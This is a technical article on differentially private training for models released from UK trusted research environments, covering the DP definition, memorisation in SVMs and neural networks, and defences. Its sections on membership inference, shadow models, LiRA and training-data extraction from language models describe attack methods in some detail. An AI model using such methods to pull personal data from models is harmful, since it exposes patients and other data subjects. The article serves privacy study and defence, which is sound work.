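# Differentially private training as the default protection against models memorising personal data

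## The recommendation and the definition of differential privacy

Differentially private training places a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect a machine-learning model. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how tight the limit is. The method matters when someone wants to publish a model trained on confidential data, because the model can retain details of individual records beyond the general pattern, which researchers call memorisation.

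*How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy*, by Papernot and Thakurta, describes a hospital model that predicts which patients will be readmitted soon after discharge. It uses age, ethnicity, insurance type and the kind of intensive care unit, together with heart rate, blood pressure and white blood cell counts over time. Other hospitals would like to have the model. One patient in the training data, whom the tutorial calls Jane Smith, has an insurer that is uncommon for people her age, and her heart rate changed in an unusual way. Somebody has to decide whether to share the model file, but nobody can tell by reading its very long list of numbers whether some of them amount to a description of Jane's stay.

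### Models that leave a trusted research environment

In the UK, this decision often falls to the staff of a trusted research environment (TRE), also known as a safe haven or secure data environment. A TRE is a secure facility where approved researchers analyse confidential data and staff check whatever leaves. The researchers see pseudonymised rows, have no internet access and cannot copy anything out. TREs organise their rules under the "Five Safes": people, projects, settings, data and outputs.

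Models are hard to check under the last heading. A checker can read a table and notice that one cell covers three people, but can't inspect a saved model this way. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, list a saved model's contents as the architecture, the parameters and some configuration details, possibly with the names of variables. They interviewed 14 UK and 6 international TREs and found no mature process for checking such files at any of them. But if TREs refuse every request to export a trained model, nobody elsewhere can reproduce the results, as *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) points out.

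GRAIMATTER, a short 2022 project led by Emily Jefferson of the University of Dundee, set out to write rules for these releases. UK Research and Innovation funded it through its DARE UK (Data and Analytics Research Environments UK) programme. The final report, DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), came out that September. The team concluded from its experiments that a person cannot tell whether a model is disclosive "simply by eyeballing it".

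The recommendation on private training is point 3 of TECH 10 (TECH 11 in the draft that DARE UK put out for consultation earlier in the year). It is addressed to people who write safe wrappers, software that surrounds a standard machine-learning library and enforces privacy rules on training. If a model's optimisation algorithm has a differentially private version, "this should always be used". The team gave support vector machines and artificial neural networks as examples. In a sub-point, they added that it "would make sense" to define ε once, in the TRE's central constraints file, so that it is consistent across model types.

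The wording is firm about the private optimiser and rather tentative about the shared ε. TECH 9, the recommendation just before this one, is firmer still in stating that TREs should not release models that researchers trained with unsafe variants, such as a non-private version where a private one is available. However, DARE UK did not expect any TRE to adopt every recommendation, and the same report includes reservations about differential privacy's effect on accuracy. Members of the team have continued to work on the problem, and the University of Dundee's *GRAIMATTER* page lists a framework called RELEASE-AI from 2025.

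### What training does

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the formula's answers fit a set of known examples. For the hospital, each example pairs a patient's measurements, x, with the outcome, y, which records whether she came back. The optimiser is the algorithm that carries out the search. Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher fixes beforehand, such as the number of steps in the search.

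The loss measures how wrong the model is about one example. For a yes-or-no outcome a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what in fact happened. If the model gave Jane a 90% chance of readmission and she did come back, the loss on her record is 0.11. If it gave her 10%, the loss is 2.30. The optimiser tries to make the average over all n records small:

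L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters. Each patient contributes one term to the sum, and the term is large if the model predicts badly for that patient.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the most common optimiser for neural networks, draws a small batch of records, computes their average gradient g, and moves the parameters from θ to θ − η·g, where the learning rate η is a small constant. It repeats this with new batches, often for thousands of steps. Whenever Jane's record is in the batch, her gradient is part of g, which is how facts about her get into the model. Ideally the parameters would pick up only general patterns, for instance that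 smokers are more likely to have heart disease, and not that Jane Smith has it. Papernot and Thakurta note that learning algorithms do not make this separation by default.

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and places it so that the gap to the nearest records on either side, the margin, is as wide as possible. In the linear form the boundary is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the file needs to hold only the weights. The kernel form can draw curved boundaries. It classifies a new patient x by her similarity to certain training patients:

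f(x) = Σ αᵢ · yᵢ · K(xᵢ, x) + b

K measures similarity, training sets the numbers αᵢ and b, and each yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class. The xᵢ are the support vectors, which are actual rows of the training data. The model cannot work without them, so anyone who receives the model file also receives those patients' rows. DARE UK therefore tells TREs to make sure that nobody can release a standard support vector classifier.

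A neural network passes the measurements through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer gives the prediction. The parameters are mainly the weights in these sums. Every patient's row influences the weights during training, although the file doesn't contain the rows as such. A large network can have more weights than there were patients, which leaves plenty of room to store details about individuals.

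### The definition

Differential privacy (DP) is defined by comparing two runs of the training procedure, one with Jane's record in the data and one without it. If both runs are about equally likely to produce any given model, then anyone who receives the model can learn very little about Jane that depends on her record having been included.

To make this exact, call two datasets neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

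Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Gaboardi's lecture slides, *Differential Privacy*, use this form. The condition covers all neighbouring pairs, so it also holds with D and D′ exchanged. Jane's presence therefore cannot make an outcome much more or much less likely.

When δ = 0, the two probabilities may differ by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0 they must be equal, so the model cannot depend on the data at all. The factor is 1.11 for ε = 0.1, 2.72 for ε = 1 and 148 for ε = 5, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The DARE UK glossary mistakenly gives the factor as ε, where the standard definition has e^ε. Under the glossary's version, ε = 1 would mean perfect privacy and ε = 5 would mean a factor of five.

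The second parameter, δ, is the amount by which a probability may exceed the limit set by ε. It has to be very small because a procedure that publishes each of the hospital's records in full with probability δ satisfies the definition, even with ε = 0. Removing Jane changes the outcome only when her record would have been published. With 10,000 patients and δ = 1/10,000, this procedure publishes at least one complete record about 63% of the time. The usual advice is therefore to set δ well below one divided by the number of records.

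The guarantee also depends on its privacy unit, which is what it covers as one record. This could be a table row, a text sequence or everything that one person contributed. Health data often have several rows per patient, one for each admission. Suppose the unit is the row, ε is 0.5, δ is zero, and Jane was admitted ten times. The factor for each admission is 1.65. For Jane as a person, the bound is ten times ε, which is 5, and the factor is 148. This multiplication is known as group privacy, and Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, treat it as a property inherent in the definition. A guarantee for whole persons is more meaningful than one for rows, but Papernot and Thakurta warn that it may be harder to achieve.

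Conventions also differ on which datasets count as neighbours. Some definitions replace one record with another, which keeps the size of the dataset fixed. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so when δ is zero, a procedure with a given ε under add-or-remove is guaranteed only 2ε under replacement. Two models reported with ε = 1 may therefore have quite different guarantees.

### Why the procedure has to be random

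DARE UK explains the definition through an attacker who knows everything in the TRE and everything about the training method, except whether sample A or sample B went into the model. This assumption is deliberately extreme, because a limit on what this attacker can find out also applies to every attacker who knows less.

Now suppose that training is deterministic, so that the same data always give the same model. The attacker can train the model once with A and once with B, and check which result matches the released model. Such training also fails the formal definition if Jane's record makes any difference to the model. Let S contain only the model that D produces. The left-hand side is then 1 and the probability on the right is 0, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ δ. This is false for any δ below 1, whatever the value of ε, because e^ε is multiplied by zero. A deterministic procedure therefore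 satisfies the definition only if its output does not depend on the data.

For this reason, an exact mean or standard deviation does not satisfy differential privacy. Neither does withholding any statistic on fewer than five people, one of the oldest practices in disclosure control. DARE UK acknowledges that this rule does not give a finite ε.

Randomness alone does not make training differentially private. Ordinary neural network training already uses random starting weights and batches, but nobody has calibrated this randomness to mask the influence of one patient's record, so it comes with no guarantee. A private optimiser has to limit each record's influence, then add enough noise to mask what remains.

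Differential privacy is therefore a property of the procedure, because the inequality is about M and doesn't refer to any particular output. A published count of 138 could be exact or could include noise, and nobody can tell which from the number alone. In the same way, TRE staff cannot establish that a model is differentially private by inspecting its file; they have to know how it was trained. As DARE UK observes, most output checks concern only what is released. This check concerns the training that produced it, which is a good reason to build the rule into the software that runs the training.

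The procedure also includes whatever the researchers do outside the training run. In an example from the same report, researchers generate fifty candidates with a private algorithm and release the one closest to a non-private model. Each of the fifty runs is private, but the procedure as a whole is not, because the researchers use the non-private model to choose among them.

### One count with noise

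A single number is enough to show how noise produces the guarantee. Suppose that 137 patients came back within a month, Jane among them. Without her the count is 136. Adding or removing one record changes a count by at most 1, and this largest possible change is the sensitivity of the count. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the recipe for counts: draw a random number from the Laplace distribution, scaled to the sensitivity, and add it to the true answer. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides, with density

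p(z) = (1/2b) · e^(−|z|/b)

and the scale b must be the sensitivity divided by ε. For a count at ε = 1, b is 1.

Suppose the published figure is 138.2. If Jane is in the data, the noise was 1.2, and the density at that point is 0.151. If she is not, the noise was 2.2, and the density is 0.055. The ratio is e^ε, or about 2.72. A published figure of 136.4 would be slightly more likely without Jane, with a ratio of 0.82. The ratio always stays between 1/2.72 and 2.72 because the two possible true counts are only 1 apart.

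At ε = 1, the noisy count is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1, it is within 30 of the true count 95% of the time, an error that would spoil a count of 137 but hardly matter for a count of 13,700. The size of the noise depends on the sensitivity and ε and does not grow with the number of patients, so large datasets have an advantage.

With Gaussian noise, which is drawn from a bell curve, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at a published figure x is (x − 136.5)/σ², where σ is the standard deviation. This grows without limit as x increases, so a large enough figure would be strong evidence that Jane is in the data. Such figures are very improbable, and δ allows for them. Gaussian noise therefore gives an (ε, δ) guarantee only with δ above zero.

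Gaussian noise seems a poor choice for a single count, but it has an advantage when the output is a long list of numbers. The scale of Laplace noise has to match the sum of the sizes of all the changes that one record can cause across the list. The scale of Gaussian noise only has to match the square root of the sum of their squares. If one record can shift each of a million numbers by 1, the sum is a million and the square root is a thousand. The gradients of a neural network are long lists of numbers, and private training normally uses Gaussian noise.

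### After the release

Two consequences of the definition matter to anyone who releases models. The first concerns post-processing, which is any further calculation on the output of a private procedure that does not go back to the data. Post-processing leaves ε and δ unchanged, so rounding the published 138.2 to 138, for example, keeps ε at 1. Likewise, recipients of a model can compress it, query it a million times or attack it using every other database they own, and the bound on what the release reveals about Jane does not change. The bound would not cover retraining the model on the same patients without noise, because that is a new procedure with access to the records.

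The other is basic composition: when several private procedures use the same data, their ε values add up, and so do their δ values. A count of readmissions and a count of deaths among the same patients, each at ε = 1, have a combined ε of 2. The ε values add because the two draws of noise are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and e^ε₁ times e^ε₂ is e^(ε₁ + ε₂). *Properties of DP* (2021), a set of lecture notes, presents composition as a test of robustness, on the ground that a security notion is too fragile if it holds only while a single algorithm is running.

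Researchers in a TRE may train one model of heart attack risk and another of lung cancer risk on the same patients, and somebody who holds both models might learn something by comparing them that neither reveals alone. In disclosure control, this is called differencing. DARE UK describes this case but excludes it from consideration. If both models are trained privately, composition bounds their combined privacy loss. There is no such total bound once a TRE also releases exact tables on the same patients, because an exact table has no finite ε. The model's own guarantee still holds, so the model can add to what an attacker already has from the tables only as much as its ε and δ allow.

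### General patterns stay visible

The guarantee covers the difference that one person's record makes, and much of what people would call private falls outside it. Dwork (2011), one of the originators of differential privacy, illustrates this with a parable. A study finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, her insurer reads the study, and her premiums go up. The study has harmed her, but it would have done so whether or not she took part, because the finding would have been the same without her. (It also helped her, since she then joined a programme to give up smoking.) Differential privacy does not hide the link between smoking and cancer, and a method that did would make medical research pointless.

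The same is true of the hospital's model. If patients with a certain combination of diagnoses usually come back within a month, a good model will reflect this, and an insurer can apply the pattern to anyone with those diagnoses, including Jane. This can be worse when the pattern is shameful or incriminating. The DARE UK glossary gives the example of a model which shows that all men aged 45 to 55 who report for treatment have traces of cocaine. Anyone who knows that a particular 50-year-old man went for treatment can then infer that he had traces of cocaine. This is called group disclosure, and the team concedes that differential privacy does not address it well. A TRE could multiply ε by the size of the group, but it would have to know the size of every sensitive group in advance.

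There is no sharp line between a fact about a person and a general pattern, and protection weakens as the group sharing the fact grows. At ε = 1 (and δ = 0), the bound for three patients who share a rare condition is a factor of about 20, which still limits what the model can reveal about them as a group. For a hundred patients the bound is e^100, which is no limit in practice. A TRE that worries about families or small communities therefore has to decide what it wants to protect before it chooses ε.

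To judge the risk to a single patient, DARE UK applies a workable criterion to the guessing of missing attributes. A released model may let people predict, say, whether someone smokes, even if that person's data was not used in training. The disclosure risk arises when the predictions are discernibly more accurate for people who were in the training data than for people who were not.

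## How trained models retain and reveal personal data

A trained model can contain personal data as stored training rows, like the support vectors of a kernel SVM, or as details encoded in its parameters, as in a neural network. An attacker can sometimes recover the encoded details just by querying the model.

### Rows in the model file

DARE UK trained a kernel SVM on an open dataset of intensive-care patients to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using six columns that included age, body mass index and liver disease. The trained model contained exact copies of 441 of the 798 training rows, or 55%. Reading them takes a line or two of Python and no skill in attacking models. The rows contain no names, but someone who already knows a patient's age, body mass index and day of admission could find the matching row and read the rest of it.

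Researchers can't simply delete the support vectors. Under DARE UK's *Green Paper* (2022), the final version of the recommendations, they can instead train a different kind of model or a differentially private version of the same kind. Otherwise, the TRE can keep the file and let outsiders query the model through a secure web service. K-nearest neighbours has the same problem because it classifies a patient by looking up the most similar patients in the training data. GRAIMATTER's safe wrappers block researchers from training it.

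Stored rows are also easy to overlook, even for specialists in this subject who have the contents of the file in front of them. In another demonstration, the team trained a Gaussian process classifier, which also predicts by similarity to training records, on 50 fictional drug users to predict who would become insolvent. In their notebook, they print the whole saved model and write that "nobody's data is directly included" in it. But the printout contains a matrix with one row for each of the 50 participants, along with the averages and standard deviations used to rescale the columns. The first age in the matrix is 0.697. Multiplying by the standard deviation, 6.256, and adding the average, 29.64, gives 34, the age of Michelle, the first participant listed. The other rows convert back in the same way.

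### Details in the parameters

A model can disclose records from its training data even if it doesn't store them. The consultation draft describes an invented diabetes study with 20 volunteers, whose model has enough adjustable numbers to give each person a separate coefficient, identified by their birthday. The study uses a blood measure called HbA1c, and in this example a reading above 50 indicates type 2 diabetes. Kristen's reading is 47 and her coefficient is −3, while Adam's reading is 63 and his coefficient is 13. Anyone who knows a participant's birthday can look up the coefficient, add 50, and get the exact reading.

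A neural network usually has ample room to store individual training examples, although nobody can read a patient's details off a single weight. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which standard networks learned to reproduce random labels. Random labels contain no general pattern, so the networks must have stored them example by example.

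Researchers attack a model to find out what it has stored. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and uses the model to fill in the rest. Extraction recovers whole training records, or long pieces of them, without the attacker having to know them beforehand. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of leakage and treats the other two as stronger attacks. An attacker who can extract Jane's record can normally also tell that she was in the data, but the reverse doesn't follow.

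### Guessing a politician's blood pressure

DARE UK illustrates attribute inference with an invented Member of Parliament. He is 62, smokes, has diabetes and asthma, and has had cancer. An attacker can find all of this online. His record is one of 200 simulated records used to train a public SVM that predicts cancer. The attacker wants to infer his weight group, out of four possible values, and his blood pressure group, out of six.

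The attacker writes out a version of the MP's record for each of the 24 combinations, submits each one, and notes the score for cancer. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, and the attacker knows the MP was in the cancer group, so the version with the highest score is the best guess. The researchers first trained the SVM with its gamma hyperparameter set to 3, then retrained it with gamma at 0.1. The table gives the five highest scores from the first model and the retrained model's scores for the same five versions.

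| Weight group | Blood pressure group | Score, gamma 3 | Score, gamma 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (true) | 2 (true) | 0.938 | 0.834 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.577 | 0.803 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.545 | 0.836 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.542 | 0.864 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.542 | 0.813 |

When gamma is 3, the true values stand out. When it is 0.1, they rank fourth of 24, and an attacker who chose the top-scoring values would get the blood pressure wrong.

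The reason lies in the similarity function K. The usual choice, and the one in this example, is

K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ · ‖xᵢ − x‖²)

where γ is gamma and ‖xᵢ − x‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two records. A record is always perfectly similar to itself, with K = 1. If two records differ by one step in one column, K is 0.05 at gamma 3 and 0.90 at gamma 0.1. So when gamma is 3, the MP's own support vector counts in full if the attacker guesses correctly, and a twentieth as much or less if any guess is off. Other patients hardly count unless they match him almost exactly. The score jumps at his true record and stays close to 0.5 for most others.

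When gamma is 0.1, many patients contribute to every score. The highest scores go to people with normal to high weight and middling blood pressure, because most of the simulated cancer patients were like that. The attacker learns a general pattern, which would have been much the same without the MP.

However, lowering gamma does not stop the model file from storing training rows. The intensive-care SVM that stored 441 rows had a gamma of 0.01, lower than either setting in this example. The attack is also easier here because the dataset is tiny. DARE UK points out that many more people would share the MP's attributes in a much larger dataset.

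On real models, the team measures this risk by dividing the attack's success rate for people in the training data by its success rate for people outside it. A ratio above 1 is the sign of a leak, and a single model can leak some attributes and not others. For a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) that predicted deaths in hospital, the ratio was above 1 for high blood pressure and below 1 for one of the heart disease variables.

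### Finding out whether he was in the study

In a second version of the story, nobody knows whether the MP has had cancer. The attacker has his other details, and the public model predicts whether cancer patients will respond to a drug. Everyone in the training data had cancer, so showing that he was in the data reveals the diagnosis.

The attacker submits the MP's record and gets a confidence of 0.938. The model might be that confident about everybody, so the attacker invents 200 patients with similar characteristics and trains a copy of the model, called a shadow model, on half of them. The shadow model's average confidence is 0.92 for the patients it was trained on and 0.54 for the others. The attacker trains a simple classifier on these two sets of confidences and applies it to the MP's 0.938. It gives a probability of 0.80 that he was in the study. If gamma is set to 0.1 in both the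 original and the shadow model, the averages are 0.93 and 0.90, and the probability falls to 0.48, which is about the same as guessing.

This attack needs the range and rough distribution of each variable, the model's settings, and the MP's own details. Researchers often publish the settings, and population statistics supply much of the rest. The classifier learned from equal numbers of members and non-members, so its 0.80 applies only if the MP had an even chance of being in the study to begin with. The evidence multiplies the odds of membership by four, so an attacker who had thought the chance was 1% should raise it only to about 4%.

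The insolvency model shows that an attacker does not always need a shadow model. Some participants had publicly said they took part in the study. When a recruitment agency ran their details through the model, it got scores close to 0.25 or 0.75, while people outside the study scored about 0.50. Among four job candidates, Michelle and Lindsay scored 0.75 and the other two scored 0.50. The agency could correctly conclude that Michelle and Lindsay had been in a study of drug users.

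### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to judge a membership attack by its accuracy over all records. Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to argue that this average hides whether an attack can identify anyone with certainty. Attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for any given person. Both are 50.05% accurate on average, even though attack A completely exposes some people and attack B is practically useless.

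The same problem appears in a real attack. The simplest membership test guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a network that they had trained on 25,000 small photographs from a standard collection, CIFAR-10, with 25,000 others held out. The network was ordinary, and they had used the normal techniques against overfitting. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable. It was better at identifying non-members, since none of the 1% of images with the highest loss had been in the training data.

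The team therefore recommends reporting an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it correctly flags) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). When the low-loss test may wrongly flag only 0.1% of non-members, it finds 0% of members. This measure suits a TRE well because a release that reliably exposes five patients out of 10,000 is a breach, regardless of the attack's average success rate.

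### The likelihood-ratio attack

The low-loss test performs badly because some records are easy to predict. A model will have a low loss on a typical patient's record whether or not it was trained on that record, so the low loss is weak evidence of membership. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the same paper, judges each record's loss against a separate standard for that record.

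Suppose the target is Jane. The attacker trains many shadow models on data similar to the hospital's, some with Jane's record and some without. Each one gives a probability p to what actually happened to her, and the attacker converts it to log(p/(1−p)), which makes the values follow a bell curve fairly closely. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the models that had Jane's record and another to those that did not. Finally, the attacker queries the real model and asks which curve makes its answer more likely:

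Λ = (density under the "with Jane" curve) / (density under the "without Jane" curve)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital's model gives p = 0.94, which converts to 2.75. Jane is unusual, so shadow models trained without her data average 0 and those trained with it average 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Λ is then about 43, which is strong evidence that she was in the data. For a typical patient, the two averages might be 2.5 and 2.8. The same answer of 0.94 then gives a Λ of 1.03, which is almost no evidence, yet any single threshold on confidence would treat the two patients alike.

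At low false-positive rates, LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks, but it can require training hundreds of shadow models, which takes a lot of computation. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes offline LiRA, a version that needs less computation. It trains shadow models only on data that excludes the target, then estimates how unlikely the real model's output would be if she had been left out. In the example, a value of 2.75 or more would then occur about 0.3% of the time.

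Recent work suggests that LiRA's published results overstate the danger from well-trained models. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) gave the attacker 256 shadow models but trained the target models with stronger measures against overfitting. These measures weakened the attack considerably. Starting from a network already trained on other data weakened it further and made the model more accurate. Josep Domingo-Ferrer, a member of the GRAIMATTER team, is a co-author of the paper.

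They also object to tests in which half the candidates are members, meaning people whose records were in the training data. Suppose an attack flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members. If half the candidates are members, 98% of the people it flags are members, but that falls to 34% if only 1% of candidates are. Jebreel and Sánchez found that precision often fell substantially when members made up 10% of candidates or fewer. The set of records that LiRA flagged as vulnerable also changed a good deal from one training run to the next.

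These criticisms are fair and probably apply to many hospital models. But the tests used photographs, traffic signs and shopping records, and the rarity argument is weaker when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that someone took part. The instability is also a problem for TREs, because if the flagged records change with each run, staff cannot tell from one simulated attack which patients are safe.

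### Extracting text from language models

Extraction is easiest to see in language models, which are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. If the training text contains someone's telephone number, the model may learn to predict that number after the words that came before it.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured memorisation by planting secrets in the training text, such as "the random number is" followed by random digits. After training, they ranked every possible number by the probability the model assigned to it. A nine-digit secret has a billion possible values, so one that the model has not memorised is very unlikely to rank near the top. Researchers call these planted records canaries and still use them to test training methods.

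Two years later, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) tested for memorisation without planting secrets. They generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out the passages that looked memorised, and checked them against the training data. They recovered hundreds of verbatim sequences, including names, telephone numbers and email addresses.

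*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a more recent measurement. The experimenters prompted GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, with an email header whose "From", "To" and "Subject" lines were empty. They did this 5,000 times in each of three runs. On average, the replies in a run contained 374 different email addresses that appear in the model's training data, which includes the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. That is about one new address for every 13 replies, from an attack that requires no special knowledge or access.

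The experimenters counted only addresses that they could find in the training data, because a language model asked for an address will nearly always write something that looks like one. This check may not be enough. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a model can reproduce text it has never seen if the text is predictable, so researchers should run the same test on comparable text from outside the training data and compare the results. Many of the Enron addresses consist of a first name, a full stop and a surname, so a model that had learned the pattern could produce some real addresses by combining common names. Some of the 374 may therefore be guesses, and the count doesn't show how many.

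None of these figures is a rate for health data. The Enron emails are public and widely copied, and a model that predicts readmission outputs a probability, not text. A language model trained on clinical notes is the closer comparison, and a sentence it memorised could contain a diagnosis.

### Why models memorise

The most familiar cause is overfitting, where a model fits its training records much better than new ones. Training only rewards low loss on the training records, and a model with enough capacity can lower that loss by storing a patient's outcome. The SVM with gamma at 3 is an extreme case. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on new records to its loss on training records, so a TRE can use this ratio as a rough warning without running any attack.

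Repetition makes memorisation worse, because a record that appears ten times pushes the parameters towards fitting it ten times as often. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that language models reproduce more of a text the more often it occurs in the training data, and that larger models memorise more. Removing duplicates helps with web pages, but is less obviously a solution for hospital data, where a patient with ten admissions has ten similar but genuine rows.

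If these were the only causes, careful training might be enough. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that there is another, which better training cannot remove. He measures how far a model memorises record i by comparing training with and without it:

mem(i) = Pr[model trained with record i predicts yᵢ] − Pr[model trained without it predicts yᵢ]

The value is near 0 for a typical patient, because the model can learn to predict her outcome from other patients' records. It is near 1 for a patient whose outcome the model gets right only because her own record was in the training data.

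Feldman argues that real data have a long tail, a large number of small groups that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of cases. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 training records, and 10% of its patients have one of 1,000 rare disorders, each affecting one patient in 10,000. By chance, about 368 of these disorders will appear exactly once in the training data. Together, they will account for about 3.7% of future patients. For each of these disorders, the model has only one person's record to learn from. If using that record makes the model right 90% of the time instead of 50%, refusing to learn from single cases lowers overall accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

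A model cannot learn only from the useful single cases, because a disorder that affects one patient in 10,000 and one that affects one in ten million look the same when each appears once in the training data. The data doesn't show which cases will recur, so to get the best accuracy the training algorithm has to fit them all, including many that will never be useful.

The argument depends on how much of the data is in the tail, and a simple task with few rare groups may need hardly any memorisation. It also shows only that the model has to retain the outcome for a rare kind of patient, which is much less than her whole record. Still, it explains why the people most exposed to attacks tend to be unusual ones such as Jane. It also implies that a differentially private model is likely to lose accuracy on rare cases, because differential privacy directly limits mem(i).

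### Settings that are safe on one dataset

GRAIMATTER tested whether a TRE could avoid the problem by keeping a list of safe settings, such as a low gamma for every SVM. It ran over a million simulated attacks on several open health datasets, varying the hyperparameters of common model types, including decision trees, random forests and SVMs. In its main test, which it calls the worst case, the attack model trains on the target model's outputs for records already labelled as members or non-members of the training data, then classifies the remaining records. No real attacker would have these labels, so the test gives a cautious estimate of what one might achieve.

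DARE UK reports that many settings for popular model types appeared safe on one dataset and were highly unsafe on another. It measured safety by the attack's AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random member (a record used in training) higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Many random forest settings had an AUC of 0.5 on one dataset and 1.0 on another. All the datasets were similar health tables. The team concluded that staff at trusted research environments (TREs) cannot rely on earlier results and should attack each model before releasing it.

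Two members of the team, Preen and Smith (2025), have since found more regularity than this suggests, at least for models that use decision trees. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, they ran LiRA on about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. Settings ranked similarly by risk across six datasets. Simple rules derived from one dataset identified the riskiest fifth of settings on the others with an average accuracy of 91% to 95%, depending on the model type. Avoiding those settings usually reduced predictive performance only slightly. For random forests on one dataset, it lowered the best achievable AUC on the prediction task by 0.005 and the AUC of the attack by 0.13.

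A TRE can use rules of this kind to decide which settings to forbid, but not to show that the remaining settings are safe, because the absolute risk still depends on the data, as Preen and Smith stress. Checking finished models for warning signs, such as predictions that only a few training records share, has the same limit. Preen and Smith found that models with all the warning signs were nearly always vulnerable to LiRA, but many models with none were vulnerable too.

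Simulated attacks have a similar weakness, since a model that withstands LiRA may still fail against a future attack. Differential privacy avoids both problems because its bound holds for any dataset and any attack.

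## Private training of support vector machines

The SVM is the easier of GRAIMATTER's two examples to make private, because ordinary SVM training already limits how much one record can change the result. A private version calculates that limit and adds enough noise to mask a change of that size. Kernel SVMs need an extra step to remove the stored training rows.

### Why one record has limited influence

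A linear SVM gives each patient a score, w·x, which is the weighted sum of her measurements, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

½‖w‖² + (C/n) · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ · (w·xᵢ))

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each term in the sum is a hinge loss. It is zero if the patient's score is at least 1 in the right direction, and rises steadily as the score falls short of that. The first part of the formula, the regulariser, penalises large weights, which keeps the margin wide. The constant C sets the balance between the two. A larger C lets training fit individual patients more closely.

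The regulariser limits Jane's influence by making the objective curve upwards in every direction. Suppose that every record has length at most 1. The slope of the hinge loss is never steeper than 1, so each patient contributes a gradient of length at most C/n. If we replace Jane with another patient, the total gradient at the old minimum changes from zero to a length of at most 2C/n. Because of the regulariser, the gradient at any point is at least as long as the distance from that point to the minimum, so the new minimum is at most 2C/n away from the old one. With C = 1 and 10,000 patients, that is 0.0002. Without the regulariser, the objective could be almost flat, and one patient could move the weights a long way.

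*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) proves this bound for differentiable losses. The proof does not cover the hinge loss, which has a corner where the score reaches 1. *Learning in a Large Function Space* (Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues, 2012) allows losses with corners, but its bound is 4C/n, twice as large. Both papers count two datasets as neighbours if replacing one record in the first gives the second.

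### Adding noise to the weights

Output perturbation is the direct way to use the bound. The researcher calculates the sensitivity s = 2C/n, trains the SVM as usual, and adds a random vector b to the weights before releasing them. The density of b is proportional to

e^(−ε‖b‖/s)

To draw b, the software picks a direction at random and then a length, which averages d·s/ε for a model with d weights.

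The proof works like the one for the noisy count. Suppose training on Jane's data gives weights w, and training with the other patient in her place gives w′. If the released weights are v, the noise was v − w in the first case and v − w′ in the second. The lengths of these two vectors differ by at most s, so the noise densities at the two vectors differ by a factor of at most e^ε.

For a model trained on 20 measurements from each of 10,000 patients, with C = 100 and ε = 1, the sensitivity is 0.02 and the noise has an average length of 0.4. Ten times as many patients would cut the average length to 0.04, while ten times as many measurements would instead raise it to 4.

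The guarantee depends on several conditions that are easy to break in practice, including a limit on the length of each record. DPpack's *svmDP*, an R implementation, scales the data before training and converts the weights back afterwards. The limits used for scaling have to come from outside the data, such as the range of heart rates that a monitor can record. If the software divides by the highest heart rate in the dataset, a single patient can determine the scaling for everyone.

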